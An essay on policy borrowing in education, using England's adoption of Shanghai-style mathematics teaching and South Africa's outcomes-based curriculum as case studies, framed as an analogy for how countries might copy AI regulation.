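# Policy borrowing in education as a model for sharing AI safety regulation, and where it fails

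## What policy borrowing means and why educators dispute it

Policy borrowing occurs when one jurisdiction deliberately adopts a policy it has seen in another. The term comes from comparative education, the study of school systems across countries. Researchers in that field call the jurisdiction that originated the policy the lender and the one that adopts it the borrower, and they have argued for more than a century over how often borrowing helps. Some hold that a sound school policy is a design other countries can use, and that a country harms its own pupils by ignoring foreign designs. Others hold that a policy works because of the teachers, parents, training colleges and habits around it, which the borrower does not acquire with the policy.

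Legislatures now face the same dispute over artificial intelligence. A parliament in a middle-sized country might want AI rules before the next election, while its ministry has perhaps three lawyers who know the subject. Parliament could pass a translation of a complete foreign statute, such as the European Union's AI Act, with its definitions, duties and fines, within a year. Or it could first find out which AI systems the country's banks, hospitals and police use, what has gone wrong with them and which office could inspect them, and then write a law based on the answers. This would take longer and might produce a worse law.

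The phrase "AI rules" covers two kinds of law. Use rules govern what people do with an AI system, such as ranking loan applicants at a bank or reading scans at a hospital. Their heavier duties fall on high-risk systems, meaning AI in uses where errors can seriously harm people, and any country with banks and hospitals is likely to have some. Frontier-developer rules govern the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, regardless of how the models are later used. They may require a company to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, or to report serious incidents to the state. Few countries have a frontier developer, so a parliament that copies these rules may have no domestic company to apply them to. School policy is closer to use rules in this respect, since every country has schools.

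Lawyers have their own term, "legal transplant," for a rule that moves from one legal system to another. Education researchers built their models of policy borrowing by studying schools, so applying those models to AI law is an analogy. It may hold for one kind of rule and fail for another.

### From travelling observers to league tables

People looked abroad for useful school practices long before comparative education was an academic field. The comparative-education scholar Gita Steiner-Khamsi (2025) writes in *Learning from elsewhere* that César-Auguste Basset, a French professor, urged his university in 1808 to send a researcher abroad to "observe, compare, and present the facts" about schools and teaching methods there. In 1816 and 1817 Marc-Antoine Jullien, a writer and former revolutionary, drew up a plan to collect such facts across Europe by questionnaire. He hoped that arranging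 them in tables for comparison would let reformers see which practices deserved adoption.

The classic text for critics of policy borrowing is a lecture Michael Sadler gave in Guildford in October 1900. Its title asked how far one can learn anything of practical value from the study of foreign systems of education. Sadler knew those systems well, having recently published volumes of reports on schools in France, Denmark, Switzerland, Prussia, Sweden and other countries. He compared borrowing from them to cutting flowers from several foreign gardens and pushing the stems into the soil at home, which will not produce a plant. Pedro Garcia and Velloso de Santisteban, in *Michael E. Sadler*, call the lecture a founding text of comparative education.

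Alexander (2009), in *'World Class Schools'*, a lecture to British comparative educators, reads the image as a caution against importing what one has not understood, rather than a ban on borrowing, which he says "has always happened". The French teacher-training college was copied in England and India. The monitorial school, in which older pupils teach younger ones, spread almost everywhere, probably from Madras. The ideas of the American philosopher John Dewey were taken up only briefly in China, the Soviet Union and Turkey, but lasted longer in England. This record does not settle the dispute, since some borrowed practices last and others do not, and it is difficult to tell beforehand which will.

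For most of the twentieth century, information about foreign school systems came as prose, in yearbooks of short national reports. Economists then began describing school systems in numbers. According to Steiner-Khamsi, the World Bank kept 116 indicators covering all sectors in 1989, and by 2024 it had 2,500 for education alone. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, launched PISA, an international test of fifteen-year-olds. Forty-three countries took part in 2000, and 80 countries and territories did in 2018. Each round produces a ranking, and officials then go to study the school systems that came top.

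Consultants based advice on the rankings. In 2007 McKinsey published a study of the best-performing school systems by Barber and Mourshed. They concluded that three things matter most: getting the right people to become teachers, developing them into effective instructors, and making sure every child receives the best possible instruction. They also said policymakers could use features of successful systems without copying whole systems, which is the opposite of Sadler's position.

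Alexander thought the conclusions banal, and his lecture is openly a polemic, but two of his objections have force regardless of its tone. Barber and Mourshed held that good teaching makes the difference, yet chose to leave pedagogy and curriculum out of the study, so a ministry that followed them would not know how to improve teaching. They also contrasted Singapore's centrally run schools with a "more decentralised" England. Alexander replied that England's central government had by then taken control of curriculum, testing, inspection and teacher training, and that Singapore has 351 schools to England's 20,000. If he is right about England, Barber and Mourshed misread a school system they could easily observe.

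### The four stages of Phillips and Ochs

When people complain that policy borrowing "failed", they may mean that the borrower chose the wrong policy, chose a good one but never funded it, or funded it but found that teachers would not use it. Phillips and Ochs (2003), in *Processes of policy borrowing in education*, offered a way to distinguish these failures by dividing borrowing into cross-national attraction, decision, implementation and internalisation. In an invented example of this process, many eight-year-olds in one country cannot read, and the education minister hears that a neighbouring country gives every child who falls behind half an hour a day alone with a specialist teacher.

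Interest in foreign schools begins with problems at home. A neighbouring country may run a reading scheme for twenty years before bad test results or an angry speech from employers makes a minister notice it. The minister could then admire any of several layers of the scheme: the belief that every child can learn to read, the daily half-hour session, or the college that trains the specialists. These are different things to borrow. The half-hour session is the easiest to see on a two-day visit, but the college is probably what makes the scheme work.

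In the decision stage, the government commits itself. It may have a budget and a plan for recruiting specialists, want a quick fix before an election, or only want to be seen announcing something. The press release is much the same in all three cases, so an outsider who counts announcements will overestimate how much borrowing takes place.

The people who carry out the scheme did not choose it. Suppose the neighbour has three thousand trained specialists and the borrower has two hundred, so head teachers give the work to classroom assistants. The union objects, the timetable is full, and the private half-hour lesson shrinks to twenty minutes with a group of five. Some of these changes may be sensible adaptations to local schools, but others remove the part that taught children to read, and nobody can tell which are which without knowing why the original worked.

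By the internalisation stage, people no longer think of the scheme as foreign. If it has gone well, the borrower's own colleges train the specialists, and new teachers assume that schools have always had them. Otherwise, all that remains may be a form that teachers fill in each term. Either way, the scheme has changed what was there before, perhaps by taking money from school libraries, and a fair evaluation has to count that change too.

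Phillips and Ochs described their scheme as a set of "explanatory and analytical devices". It helps diagnose why a borrowed policy failed, but it does not predict which ones will succeed. A poor result after the two hundred specialists have been spread over ten thousand schools is weak evidence about the neighbour's design. The scheme also shows a parliament considering a foreign AI statute how much remains after the vote. Passing the law completes only the second stage, and the inspectors, forms and court cases belong to the later ones. The scheme's weakness is that its tidy order encourages the assumption that a government borrows to solve the problem it names.

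### Reception, translation and externalisation

Steiner-Khamsi drops that assumption. She studies how a foreign policy is useful to the people who cite it, and she uses three terms. Reception is the stage at which local actors notice and choose a foreign policy, together with their reasons for choosing it. Translation covers the changes they make to the policy as they put it into practice. Externalisation means citing a foreign example to win a domestic argument.

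In *Policy-Borrowing and Lending in Comparative and International Education*, Steiner-Khamsi recalls being puzzled by anti-racist education. Progressive policymakers in several European countries insisted that they had borrowed the idea from abroad, although their own versions barely resembled the supposed original. She noticed that they made these claims when they were under pressure to justify a controversial reform. She found a general explanation in the work of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who treated education, law, science and politics as systems that mostly refer to themselves. At moments of uncertainty, such a system takes in something from outside and restates it in its own terms.

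Steiner-Khamsi (2004), in *The Global Politics of Educational Borrowing and Lending*, argued that borrowing becomes more likely when small reforms have failed and a prolonged policy conflict has reached deadlock. By then every domestic authority has taken a side, so neither the unions' experts nor the ministry's can settle the dispute. The government appeals to a foreign success, or better still an "international standard", because it seems to stand above the quarrel. In the invented reading case, the minister may have wanted specialist teachers for a decade while the finance ministry refused. The neighbour's results give the minister a new argument for them, whether or not the country later adopts the neighbour's reading scheme.

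If this is right, the date of a reform should depend more on quarrels at home than on new evidence from abroad. The local version should differ from the original wherever the winning side had other plans. References to particular countries should also fade as a policy spreads. Early adopters name the country they are learning from, while later ones have dozens to choose from and speak of best practice. By then the policy has become, in Steiner-Khamsi's phrase, "everyone's and nobody's reform". Her example is quality assurance in universities, which at least 48 countries adopted between 1983 and 2010. At that stage, policy analysts sometimes have to define a local problem to fit a solution already on offer.

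Steiner-Khamsi's most detailed evidence comes from Norway's 2006 school reform. The five expert commissions that prepared the reform together cited 469 texts, and the education ministry's two policy papers cited only 22 of those. She summarizes this as a loss of 95% of the commissions' knowledge on the way to the ministry. That figure exaggerates the loss. The 22 shared texts were 9.5% of the ministry's references, which implies a total of roughly 230. Even if the ministry had taken every reference from the commissions, about half of the 469 texts would have gone unused. It is more telling that about nine in ten of the ministry's references were to texts the commissions had not cited.

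Twenty of the 22 shared texts came from a single commission report, *In the First Row* (2003). The report relied heavily on OECD recommendations and argued for a competency-based curriculum and a national testing system, both of which the OECD was promoting worldwide. Steiner-Khamsi treats it as a typical externalisation, in which the authority of the OECD and of other countries served to justify deep change at home. Citation lists are an incomplete record of influence, because officials can absorb a commission's advice without repeating its footnotes. Still, the ministry used the commission with the international references, as she would expect.

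Latvia shows how much translation can change a borrowed policy. Teachers College's *A Borrower and Lender Be* (2005) recounts that Soviet Latvia had separate schools for different ethnic and language groups. Latvian politicians who hoped to enter the European Union, which required decent treatment of minorities, adopted the phrase "multicultural education" and used it to defend separate schools as a way to preserve Latvian language and culture. "Borrowing is never wholesale," Steiner-Khamsi commented. The case resembles what development scholars call isomorphic mimicry, copying the outward form of a working institution without its ability to do the job, though the Latvian politicians borrowed only a phrase.

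This account leaves open whether a borrowed policy helps anyone, because Steiner-Khamsi chose to set aside the features of the policies themselves and study why, how and when people cite them. A minister's motives for importing a reading scheme don't determine whether it works. There is also some danger that the theory fits everything, since almost every reform comes with a domestic dispute that a researcher can point to. And the theory was never meant to cover every borrower equally. Steiner-Khamsi noted in 2004 that the outside pressure to reform is real in low-income countries, because it comes through international agreements. A government there may cite the international community simply because the international community is insisting on reform.

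### Which countries the advisers cite

A reference society is a country that others habitually take as their model. Prussia was one for Peter the Great, and Germany was one for nineteenth-century Britain. Finland, Singapore and South Korea have since become reference societies through their test rankings, although rank is only part of the attraction. Steiner-Khamsi reports that when the OECD invited policy experts to choose countries to learn from, those from Ecuador, Guatemala, Honduras and Paraguay consistently picked other Spanish- or Portuguese-speaking countries, while those from Senegal, Zambia and Cambodia chose a mixed group that included the test leaders. A shared language may well be a sensible criterion, because visitors who can talk to teachers will learn more than those who can read only the ranking.

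In *Instruments of lesson-drawing*, Seitzer, Baek and Steiner-Khamsi (2023) counted how often the two largest international advisers on schooling, the OECD and the World Bank, mention each country. They used software to search 131 OECD reports and 145 World Bank reports for the names of countries and their peoples. The reports, published between 1998 and 2021, reviewed national school policies and recommended changes. The search found 28,925 mentions of 167 countries, mostly in the OECD reports.

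| Most cited in 131 OECD reports | Mentions | Most cited in 145 World Bank reports | Mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,057 | United States | 1,217 |
| England | 906 | Singapore | 336 |
| United Kingdom | 804 | Japan | 247 |
| Australia | 786 | England | 238 |
| Germany | 723 | South Korea | 235 |
| Finland | 713 | China | 197 |
| All countries | 23,008 | All countries | 5,917 |

The United States accounts for about 9% of the OECD's mentions and a fifth of the World Bank's. Test results cannot explain these shares. Alexander pointed out that an American law of 1994 declared that the country's pupils would be first in the world in mathematics and science by 2000, yet they were well down the table in the 2006 PISA round. Finland, which came first in the first round, is sixth in the OECD's count. Steiner-Khamsi argues that the favourites are of two kinds, the countries with the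 best test results and the early adopters of market-style reform, which gave schools more autonomy and held them to account for results. The United States, Britain and Australia belong to the second group. This reading is plausible, and it would mean that the advisers chose their models partly on the basis of reforms they already favoured.

The count is cruder than the table suggests. The software may have picked up country names from statistical tables, and it treated England and the United Kingdom as separate entries. It also did not separate praise from warning. Seitzer and colleagues answer that organisations which depend on their members are unlikely to use one as a bad example. That may be true, but mentions can also be neutral, and a large country with plenty of data and researchers will collect many of those. The figures are better evidence of which school systems the advisers pay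 attention to than of which ones anybody copied. Neither organisation mentioned 28 of the countries that the United Nations recognises.

The OECD tends to point one country towards another's experience, while the World Bank mostly measures countries against its own benchmarks and names few examples. This difference may matter more to a borrower than the ranking does. A ministry that borrows a policy from Germany can send someone there to see what the policy needs in order to work, but it has no such place to visit if it borrows from a benchmark.

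It is also unclear how many ministries read this advice. The overview of the World Bank series had 1,108 downloads between January 2014 and October 2021, a small number for a flagship programme, and more than half were in the United States. That count does not include copies that officials pass to each other, and the Bank can also press its ideas through loans.

### What each side has to show

The best argument for borrowing starts from how much countries have in common. Children everywhere have to learn to read, and arithmetic is the same in every classroom. A small ministry cannot afford to invent and test five mathematics curricula, whereas a foreign one comes with textbooks, teachers' guides and a record of what went wrong. David Reynolds and colleagues, whom Alexander quotes as his opponents, argued that countries that look for good practice only within their own borders will miss valuable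 practices elsewhere. They suspected that critics were "taking refuge" in the uniqueness of every context. The charge has some merit. Officials who dislike a reform can dismiss its success abroad by saying that Finland is too monocultural, Shanghai too urban or Singapore too dependent on private tutors. They can use local differences to support their side of a domestic argument, just as they can use foreign examples.

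Defenders of locally developed policy have a better case than those excuses suggest. A ranking can show that a country's pupils did well, but not which of the country's many practices was responsible, and the visible ones may work because of teachers' pay or parents' habits. People who developed a policy themselves also know why each part is there, so they can fix it when it fails, which people who borrowed it often cannot do. Alexander replied to Reynolds that comparative researchers study context to learn why "what works" works in one place and may or may not work in another. His argument allows borrowing, provided that people study the context first.

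Much of the disagreement is about how far a policy's success depends on the policy itself rather than its surroundings, and that surely varies from one policy to the next. A clearer way to set out long division depends little on where it is used, but the scheme of specialist reading teachers needs a college, a pay scale and head teachers willing to give up the room. Both sides also tend to choose comparisons that favour their case. Enthusiasts compare the foreign policy at its best with the local one as it is, while sceptics compare a badly introduced borrowed policy with a home-grown one that nobody has written yet and that an understaffed ministry may write badly.

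The arguments that countries share problems and that borrowing saves effort apply fairly well to AI rules, at least to rules on how AI is used, since a bank's loan software can treat applicants unfairly in any country. The argument that a borrowed policy has already been tested is weak when the country it comes from passed its law only a year or two earlier. In education, researchers can at least test a borrowed method by introducing it in some schools, leaving similar schools as they were, and comparing what the pupils learn.

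## England's adoption of Shanghai mathematics teaching

In 2014 England's government began borrowing Shanghai's way of teaching mathematics in primary schools, and it paid researchers to find out whether pupils learned more as a result. Shanghai's fifteen-year-olds had come top in mathematics in the 2012 round of PISA, while England's came 26th. *Experts to visit Shanghai to raise UK maths standards*, a 2014 government announcement, put the gap at three years of schooling and said that the children of manual workers in Shanghai did better than the children of highly paid professionals in the UK. Elizabeth Truss, the education minister who led the visit, said that "teaching practices and a positive philosophy" made the difference.

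Nick Gibb, the schools minister, reasoned in the same way in a July 2016 speech, *Building a renaissance in mathematics teaching*. He said that children in Korea, Singapore, Hong Kong and Shanghai were no different from English ones, but that there was "something different about their approach to teaching maths". Even if he was right about the children, his conclusion about teaching does not follow, because Shanghai's teachers, textbooks and families also differed from England's.

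Truss also said that England's new national curriculum had borrowed from Shanghai and Singapore "because we know it works". The changes she was defending included teaching fractions earlier. When Shanghai teachers later worked in English schools, they told the evaluators that England taught fractions too early, before pupils had a secure grasp of the basics. On this point at least, the foreign example seems to have been an externalisation, which lent authority to a reform ministers already wanted.

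### What the schools took from Shanghai

The exchange began in September 2014, when 60 teachers and school leaders from 45 English primary schools visited Shanghai. Over the following winter, 59 Chinese teachers taught in 48 English primaries, where local teachers watched and discussed the lessons. Some regional organisers had only a week or two to choose the schools, according to *Longitudinal Evaluation of the Mathematics Teacher Exchange* (Boylan, Wolstenholme and colleagues, 2016), the first report from a team at Sheffield Hallam University.

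The National Centre for Excellence in the Teaching of Mathematics (NCETM), which ran the exchange for the government, called the English version "teaching for mastery". It is based on the belief that nearly every child can learn the same mathematics at about the same pace. The teacher takes the whole class through a topic in very small steps, asks many questions and expects answers in correct mathematical language. Pupils who finish quickly get harder problems on the same topic instead of moving on, and those who fall behind get extra help, ideally the same day. Before the exchange, children in a typical English lesson sat at tables grouped by ability, and each table had different work.

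Schools adopted the classroom methods more readily than the arrangements that supported them in Shanghai. Teachers asked more questions, used more diagrams and moved pupils from tables grouped by ability into pairs or rows. About a third of the schools introduced daily extra help. A small number set homework more often, and only two tried using specialist mathematics teachers. Boylan and colleagues judged that, in the first year, six of the 48 schools made major changes across all or nearly all year groups, 32 made moderate changes and ten changed little. The regional networks that spread the method were also trying out Singapore's textbooks, so "mastery" soon meant a mixture of Shanghai and Singapore methods.

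### Two lessons a day

A primary mathematics teacher in Shanghai has a very different job from one in England, as the comparison by Boylan and colleagues makes clear.

| | Shanghai | England |
|---|---|---|
| Who teaches mathematics | A specialist who studied it at university and teaches nothing else | Usually a generalist who teaches most subjects |
| Daily teaching | Two 35-minute lessons, plus extra help for pupils | Almost a full timetable |
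| Preparation | More time than teaching | A small amount during the school day |
| Class | 40 to 50 pupils of all levels | About 30, often grouped by attainment |
| Extra help | Daily, from the class teacher | Often from a teaching assistant, for a term or a year |
| Joint training | 340 to 560 hours in the first five years | Limited opportunities in mathematics |
| Homework | Daily | Weekly |

Families also differed. Most Shanghai pupils were only children and usually had two parents and four grandparents to support their schoolwork. Boylan and colleagues did not cover paid tutoring, which could also have raised Shanghai's scores.

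Gibb knew that teachers in Shanghai taught fewer hours. Camden's *Schools minister admits Shanghai maths teachers only do 'two lessons a day'* reports that he called the lighter load "a luxury that Shanghai has" and said of the system, "we can't take the whole package". James Bowen, of a school leaders' union, replied that his members would not object if the government wanted to import the preparation time too. Lianghuo Fan, who taught mathematics in China before moving to an English university, told Tes, a magazine for teachers, that he used to teach ten or twelve classes a week in China. He thought lighter workloads and better classroom discipline both contributed to Shanghai's results.

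### The Sheffield Hallam evaluation

The organisers had already picked the schools when the evaluation began, so the researchers could not assign schools to the exchange at random. In *Longitudinal Evaluation of the Mathematics Teacher Exchange*, Demack, Jay and colleagues (2017) instead matched each of 47 exchange schools with the 20 other English primaries that most resembled it in 2013/14 on ten measures, including earlier results, size and poverty. They then compared the schools' national results for five successive year groups, from 2012/13, before the exchange, to 2016/17.

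In English schools, teachers judged whether each of their seven-year-old pupils had met or exceeded the expected standard, and eleven-year-olds sat a marked test. *Mathematics Teacher Exchange* (Boylan, Wolstenholme and colleagues, 2019) reported the final results as effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely pupils' scores vary. English researchers usually count an effect size of 0.10 to 0.18 as about two months of extra progress. The main analysis used the 33 exchange schools and 556 comparison schools that had complete records for all five years.

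| Exchange schools, 2017 results | Outcome | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with complete records | Exceeding the standard at 7 | +0.09 | −0.03 to +0.21 |
| All with complete records | Meeting the standard at 7 | +0.08 | −0.02 to +0.18 |
| All with complete records | Test score at 11 | −0.01 | −0.13 to +0.11 |
| 12 with the fullest implementation | Exceeding the standard at 7 | +0.31 | +0.11 to +0.52 |
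| 12 with the fullest implementation | Meeting the standard at 7 | +0.22 | +0.04 to +0.40 |
| 16 with at least substantial implementation | Exceeding the standard at 7 | +0.23 | +0.06 to +0.41 |
| 16 with at least substantial implementation | Meeting the standard at 7 | +0.19 | +0.04 to +0.34 |
| 9 with the fullest implementation | Test score at 11 | +0.07 | −0.17 to +0.30 |
| 10 with at least substantial implementation | Test score at 11 | +0.10 | −0.12 to +0.32 |

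The age-11 figures are adjusted for the same pupils' results at seven. Taking part in the exchange made no detectable difference at either age. At eleven, the upper end of the interval for all the schools is +0.11, which makes a large average gain very unlikely. Individual schools varied a good deal. In 2017, 18 of the 33 scored above their own comparison schools and 13 scored below.

The matching was imperfect. The exchange schools had their largest lead in 2013, more than a year before anyone went to Shanghai. When the team matched schools again using both 2013 and 2014 data, the 2017 effects were 0.00 for exceeding the standard at age seven and +0.01 at age eleven.

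The best evidence for the method is the gains at age seven in the schools that implemented it most fully, but these schools were already somewhat ahead, which weakens the evidence. In 2014, 34.9% of pupils in the twelve fullest adopters exceeded the standard, against 27.4% in their comparison schools. In 2017, the figures were 34.3% and 23.3%. The assessment changed in between, so only the gap is comparable, and it grew from 7.5 percentage points to 11. The gap in the share of pupils meeting the standard is more persuasive, since it grew from nothing to almost six points.

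The teachers who made these judgements had also spent two years on the new method. According to Tes' *DfE Shanghai maths programme has ‘no impact’ on KS2 results* (2019), the researchers raised the possibility of "unconscious systematic bias". Teachers believed that pupils enjoyed mathematics more, but a survey of the pupils did not support this. The team relied on one interviewee in each school to say how fully the school had adopted the method. Boylan and colleagues recommended an independently marked test for seven-year-olds, which would help to settle whether the gain was real.

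### The minister's reading and the researchers'

The government published the final results on 25 January 2019 with a press release, *Shanghai maths exchange shows power of international partnership*. In it Gibb called the exchange "a positive influence on our schools" and pointed to a marked increase in whole-class teaching. Officials listed the gains at age seven in schools that had fully adopted the programme, and left out the result at age eleven. They added that the programme had changed since the evaluation.

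Mark Boylan, who led the research, was much less impressed. In *Maths teaching for mastery*, he compared the gain at age seven to what a school might expect from starting Philosophy for Children, a classroom discussion programme. He did not expect the policy to produce the big gains politicians had hoped for. He also anticipated the government's point about the newer version, writing that many of the exchange schools had since joined the later training and some were leading it.

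Boylan's reading is better than Gibb's because the exchange's stated measure of success was its effect on pupils' attainment, though Gibb was right that teachers had changed how they taught. The government had also committed £41 million to mastery teaching before the evidence on attainment existed. Gibb announced the money in July 2016, on the day the first Sheffield Hallam report came out, when the team had only interviews and surveys. In Phillips and Ochs's terms, the government decided to expand the policy when implementation had barely begun.

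### Trials of Mathematics Mastery

Randomised trials are a better test of whether a teaching method causes a gain, and researchers have run two on a related programme. Mathematics Mastery, developed by the education charity Ark, draws on teaching in Singapore and Shanghai and covers fewer topics in greater depth. Vignoles, Jerrim and Cowan (2015), in *Mathematics Mastery*, randomly assigned 90 primary schools to start the programme or carry on as usual for a year. They then tested 4,176 five- and six-year-olds in the 83 schools that completed the trial. Pupils in the programme scored 0.10 standard deviations higher, equivalent to about two months' progress. The confidence interval ran from −0.01 to +0.21, so chance could explain the difference.

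A second trial, with eleven- and twelve-year-olds in 50 secondary schools, produced a gain of about one month. The pooled trials, which covered 127 schools and 10,114 pupils according to Ark's *Independent evaluation shows Mathematics Mastery pupils doing better than their peers*, showed a statistically significant gain of one month, or an effect size below 0.10 on the usual scale. Jerrim and Vignoles (2016), in *The link between East Asian ‘mastery’ teaching methods and English children's mathematics*, called the effect modest and the cost relatively low. The primary programme cost about £131 per pupil in its first year, so it may still have been worth buying.

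Ark expected the benefit to last because pupils would stay in the programme as they moved up the school. In *Mathematics Mastery evaluation, Key Stage 2, 2018-19*, Plaister and Thomson (2021) looked for this benefit in national test results at age eleven, comparing schools that had signed up with similar schools that had not. They found effects of 0.00 in 2018, across 22 schools, and 0.03 in 2019, across 63, neither of them statistically significant. The programme began with the youngest classes, and schools in the study had joined in 2012 and 2013, so some of these pupils could have been in it for up to six years. However, Plaister and Thomson included every school that had signed up, even any that had barely used the materials.

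Results were better in further education colleges, where many students retake the mathematics examination they did not pass at sixteen. Researchers at the University of Nottingham ran a randomised trial of mastery teaching in these colleges in 2021/22. One group of teachers received training and model lessons, and another also took part in lesson study, in which teachers plan lessons together and watch each other teach them. Both groups' students improved their examination scores compared with students whose teachers were in neither group. Colleges are very different from primary schools, but lesson study resembles the joint preparation that Shanghai's teachers have and England's mostly lack.

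The wider programme has kept growing. Archimedes NE Maths Hub's *Maths Hubs Programme Annual Report 2024/25 Published* (2026) reports that 61% of English schools worked with one of the regional networks. Mattock (2026), in *Is it time to look beyond ‘teaching for mastery’ in maths?*, argued that more pupils were reaching the top levels but no more were moving out of the bottom ones, even though the method is meant to bring the whole class along. He also cited a 2025 review in which only 39% of pupils in the first year of secondary school said their teacher showed how topics link together, though such links are a central idea of the method.

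NCETM's *Maths Hubs Programme Annual Report 2024/25* cites a 2023 international test that placed England among the best performers outside East Asia. Ministers once reasoned the same way about Shanghai, attributing its high test results to its teaching methods. England also introduced a new curriculum and new tests in the same period as mastery teaching, and their effects cannot be separated using its rank alone.

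### Why the gains were so small

A gain of one or two months is tiny compared with a gap of three years. The lessons may never have been the main cause of Shanghai's scores. Many other factors could explain them, including specialist teachers, hours of preparation, daily homework and help from grandparents. If these factors account for most of the scores, a country that copied only the lessons should see little or no improvement, which is roughly what England saw. But the English results cannot prove this, because the gain could also be small if good lessons matter a great deal but teachers need Shanghai's working day to deliver them. One English teacher who had watched the Shanghai lessons told the evaluators: "We don't have the time to spend on designing lessons that they do."

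This is close to Boylan's own view that the method has "not yet really had a fair test" without the system around it. The most committed schools had better results at age seven, which gives some support to the idea that partial implementation was to blame. But schools that manage to change their teaching thoroughly may simply be better run, and the most committed schools showed no significant gain at age eleven. Gibb had also ruled out the Shanghai timetable from the start, so partial implementation was part of the policy, and anyone who says the method needs the whole package is defending a different policy from the one England adopted.

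Pupils may also have needed more time to benefit from the new teaching. The eleven-year-olds tested in 2017 had started school under the old teaching and had at most a few years of the new, and teachers were most reluctant to change in the final year, when national tests were approaching. This was a reasonable defence in 2019, but the age-11 results for Mathematics Mastery have weakened it.

On this evidence, the lessons probably help a little, and much of Shanghai's lead probably comes from things England did not borrow. Boylan, Maxwell and colleagues (2018), in *The mathematics teacher exchange and 'mastery' in England*, reviewed research on the individual practices and found good support for many of them, but doubted that the policy as a whole would meet its aims. Boylan later observed that the practices he would recommend were much like those English inspectors had favoured before England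 looked to Shanghai. England might have got much of the benefit by giving its teachers more time to use what they already knew.

### What a comparison group can tell a borrower

The Sheffield Hallam team compared exchange schools with similar schools, so it could estimate whether results improved more in the exchange schools, and by roughly how much. The comparison mattered because teachers believed that results were improving, and their reports would otherwise have been the main evidence. The team could make it only because schools across England report results in the same national assessments, and AI law has no comparable measure.

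The design cannot show that the exchange caused a difference. Demack and colleagues matched schools using records that do not show whether a school has an energetic head teacher or a keen mathematics department. Such schools may be more likely to volunteer, and might have improved without the exchange. Random assignment deals with this problem, although the schools in the Mathematics Mastery trials had also volunteered.

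A comparison group also measures only the difference between two sets of schools. The 2014 curriculum encouraged every primary school to keep the class together and deepen pupils' understanding, so some comparison schools were probably using parts of the method too. If mastery teaching had raised results everywhere, the gap between the groups would have stayed small. Boylan and colleagues thought this unlikely, because their survey did not suggest that the method had spread that widely. Comparisons among English schools cannot show why Shanghai's pupils do well, because none of those schools had Shanghai's working conditions.

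In 2019, Boylan and colleagues recommended randomised trials of teaching for mastery. NCETM's *Evaluating our programmes in 2025/26* announced independent randomised trials of two NCETM programmes, but not of the main primary mastery programme. One of the two is on number skills for the youngest pupils, and the other is for secondary teachers who are not mathematics specialists.

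## South Africa's outcomes-based curriculum and Kenya's contract teachers

England borrowed only a teaching method, for schools that already had trained teachers and textbooks. In 1997 South Africa's first democratic government adopted outcomes-based education, a foreign design for the whole curriculum, though many of its schools lacked pencils and exercise books. It gave up the policy after twelve years. Kenya's government had a comparable problem in 2010, when it took over a scheme for hiring contract teachers that had worked well in small trials. In both countries, people had to carry out the policy in conditions different from those its designers had in mind.

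### How outcomes-based education reached South Africa

A conventional syllabus lists what teachers should cover, such as the causes of a war or the parts of a plant. The designers of an outcomes-based curriculum first decide what pupils should be able to do when they leave school, then plan lessons and assessments to get them there. The American educationist William Spady, one of the strongest influences on South Africa's planners, promoted a "transformational" version that drops the boundaries between subjects.

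The government named its version Curriculum 2005, after the year by which it wanted every grade to use it. Eight learning areas replaced the old subjects, and history and geography were no longer taught as separate subjects. The curriculum set 66 "specific outcomes" and left teachers, now called facilitators, to find much of the content. One aim in a draft for the human and social sciences was that pupils should "participate in debate and decision-making", which a teacher could apply to almost any topic.

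Outcomes-based education came to South Africa through the trade unions. COSATU, a federation of unions, wanted employers to recognise what workers had learned on the job, since a certificate could bring better pay and promotion. In the early 1990s it took up competency-based training, which Australia and New Zealand were then debating. The National Training Board adopted the idea, and a plan for a single qualifications framework for job training and education extended it to schools. Officials later changed the word "competencies" to "outcomes". *From Policy to Practice* (Cross, Mungadi and Rouhani, 2002) traces this route, drawing partly on a doctoral thesis by Carol Anne Spreen. Spreen found that activists from outside the education establishment, with strong international ties, had set the new agenda for schools.

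South Africa also had a home-grown plan. From 1990 the National Education Policy Investigation brought together researchers, teachers, students and trade unionists from the movement against apartheid, and in 1992 published twelve reports on what should replace apartheid schooling. The reports did not mention outcomes-based education. They also contained little about how schools would carry out the proposals, because the investigators assumed that wide consultation would make this go smoothly. A home-grown policy can evidently be as impractical as a borrowed one.

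### A break with apartheid schooling

The new government could hardly keep the old curriculum. Apartheid's education officials had run racially segregated departments, and their last reform plans still based curriculum choices on the supposed cultures of racial and ethnic groups. The government first cut only the most offensive passages from the old syllabuses. Importing a complete foreign model would be a much more visible change. South Africa fits well with Steiner-Khamsi's argument that governments often import a policy "to signal symbolically a rupture with the past".

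The foreign label soon faded, as she would also expect. In January 1998, the introduction to *Outcomes-based education*, a debate between Jansen and Potenza (1998), called Curriculum 2005 "our home-grown version". This was less than a year after the launch, though a single phrase is weak evidence.

Researchers still disagree about how far the policy was borrowed. Schmidt (2025), in *Curriculum Reform in South Africa*, calls it a clearly borrowed policy that failed, and says South Africans accepted it uncritically. Cross and colleagues deny this, and their account of the unions' part is persuasive, because COSATU had its own reasons for wanting the idea and pursued it for years. Schmidt also says that outcomes-based education had proved effective in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and parts of the United States, but cites no results from any of them. According to Cross and colleagues, it was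 still an experiment in most places, confined to vocational courses in Scotland and unpopular with American states. If so, South Africa introduced a national policy that no lending country had shown to work across a school system.

### Jansen's ten reasons

Jonathan Jansen, an education professor in Durban, predicted that South Africa's outcomes-based curriculum would fail. He gave ten reasons, about half of which concerned schools' ability to carry out the policy. He first presented his paper in March 1997, the month the education minister launched the curriculum, and later published it as *Curriculum Reform in South Africa* (Jansen, 1998).

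Teachers would have to learn more than fifty new terms, some of which had already changed meaning. The design assumed highly qualified teachers, and Jansen thought anyone who expected to find them everywhere had not spent enough time in an average South African classroom. He expected teachers to fall back on what they knew, breaking each outcome into hundreds of small objectives and ticking them off. The paperwork would grow as well. When the government had earlier told schools to assess pupils continuously, most had given more tests of the same kind. The policy also needed retrained principals, new textbooks, smaller classes and different examinations, but the government was cutting teaching posts and raising class sizes. Teachers would prepare pupils for the traditional school-leaving examination as long as it remained.

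Jansen's other objections were to the model itself. He argued that one can specify in advance what it means to repair a bicycle tube, but not what it means to appreciate a poem. Because the curriculum did not define the content, an outcome such as appreciating the national heritage could serve Afrikaner nationalism in one school and a militant ethnic Africanism in another. The curriculum also did not commit anyone to opposing racism. Officials promised that it would help the economy grow, but Jansen knew of no research linking a new school curriculum to growth. He also found it strange that a movement that had valued open, democratic processes let a small group of experts, many of them white, design a curriculum around end results.

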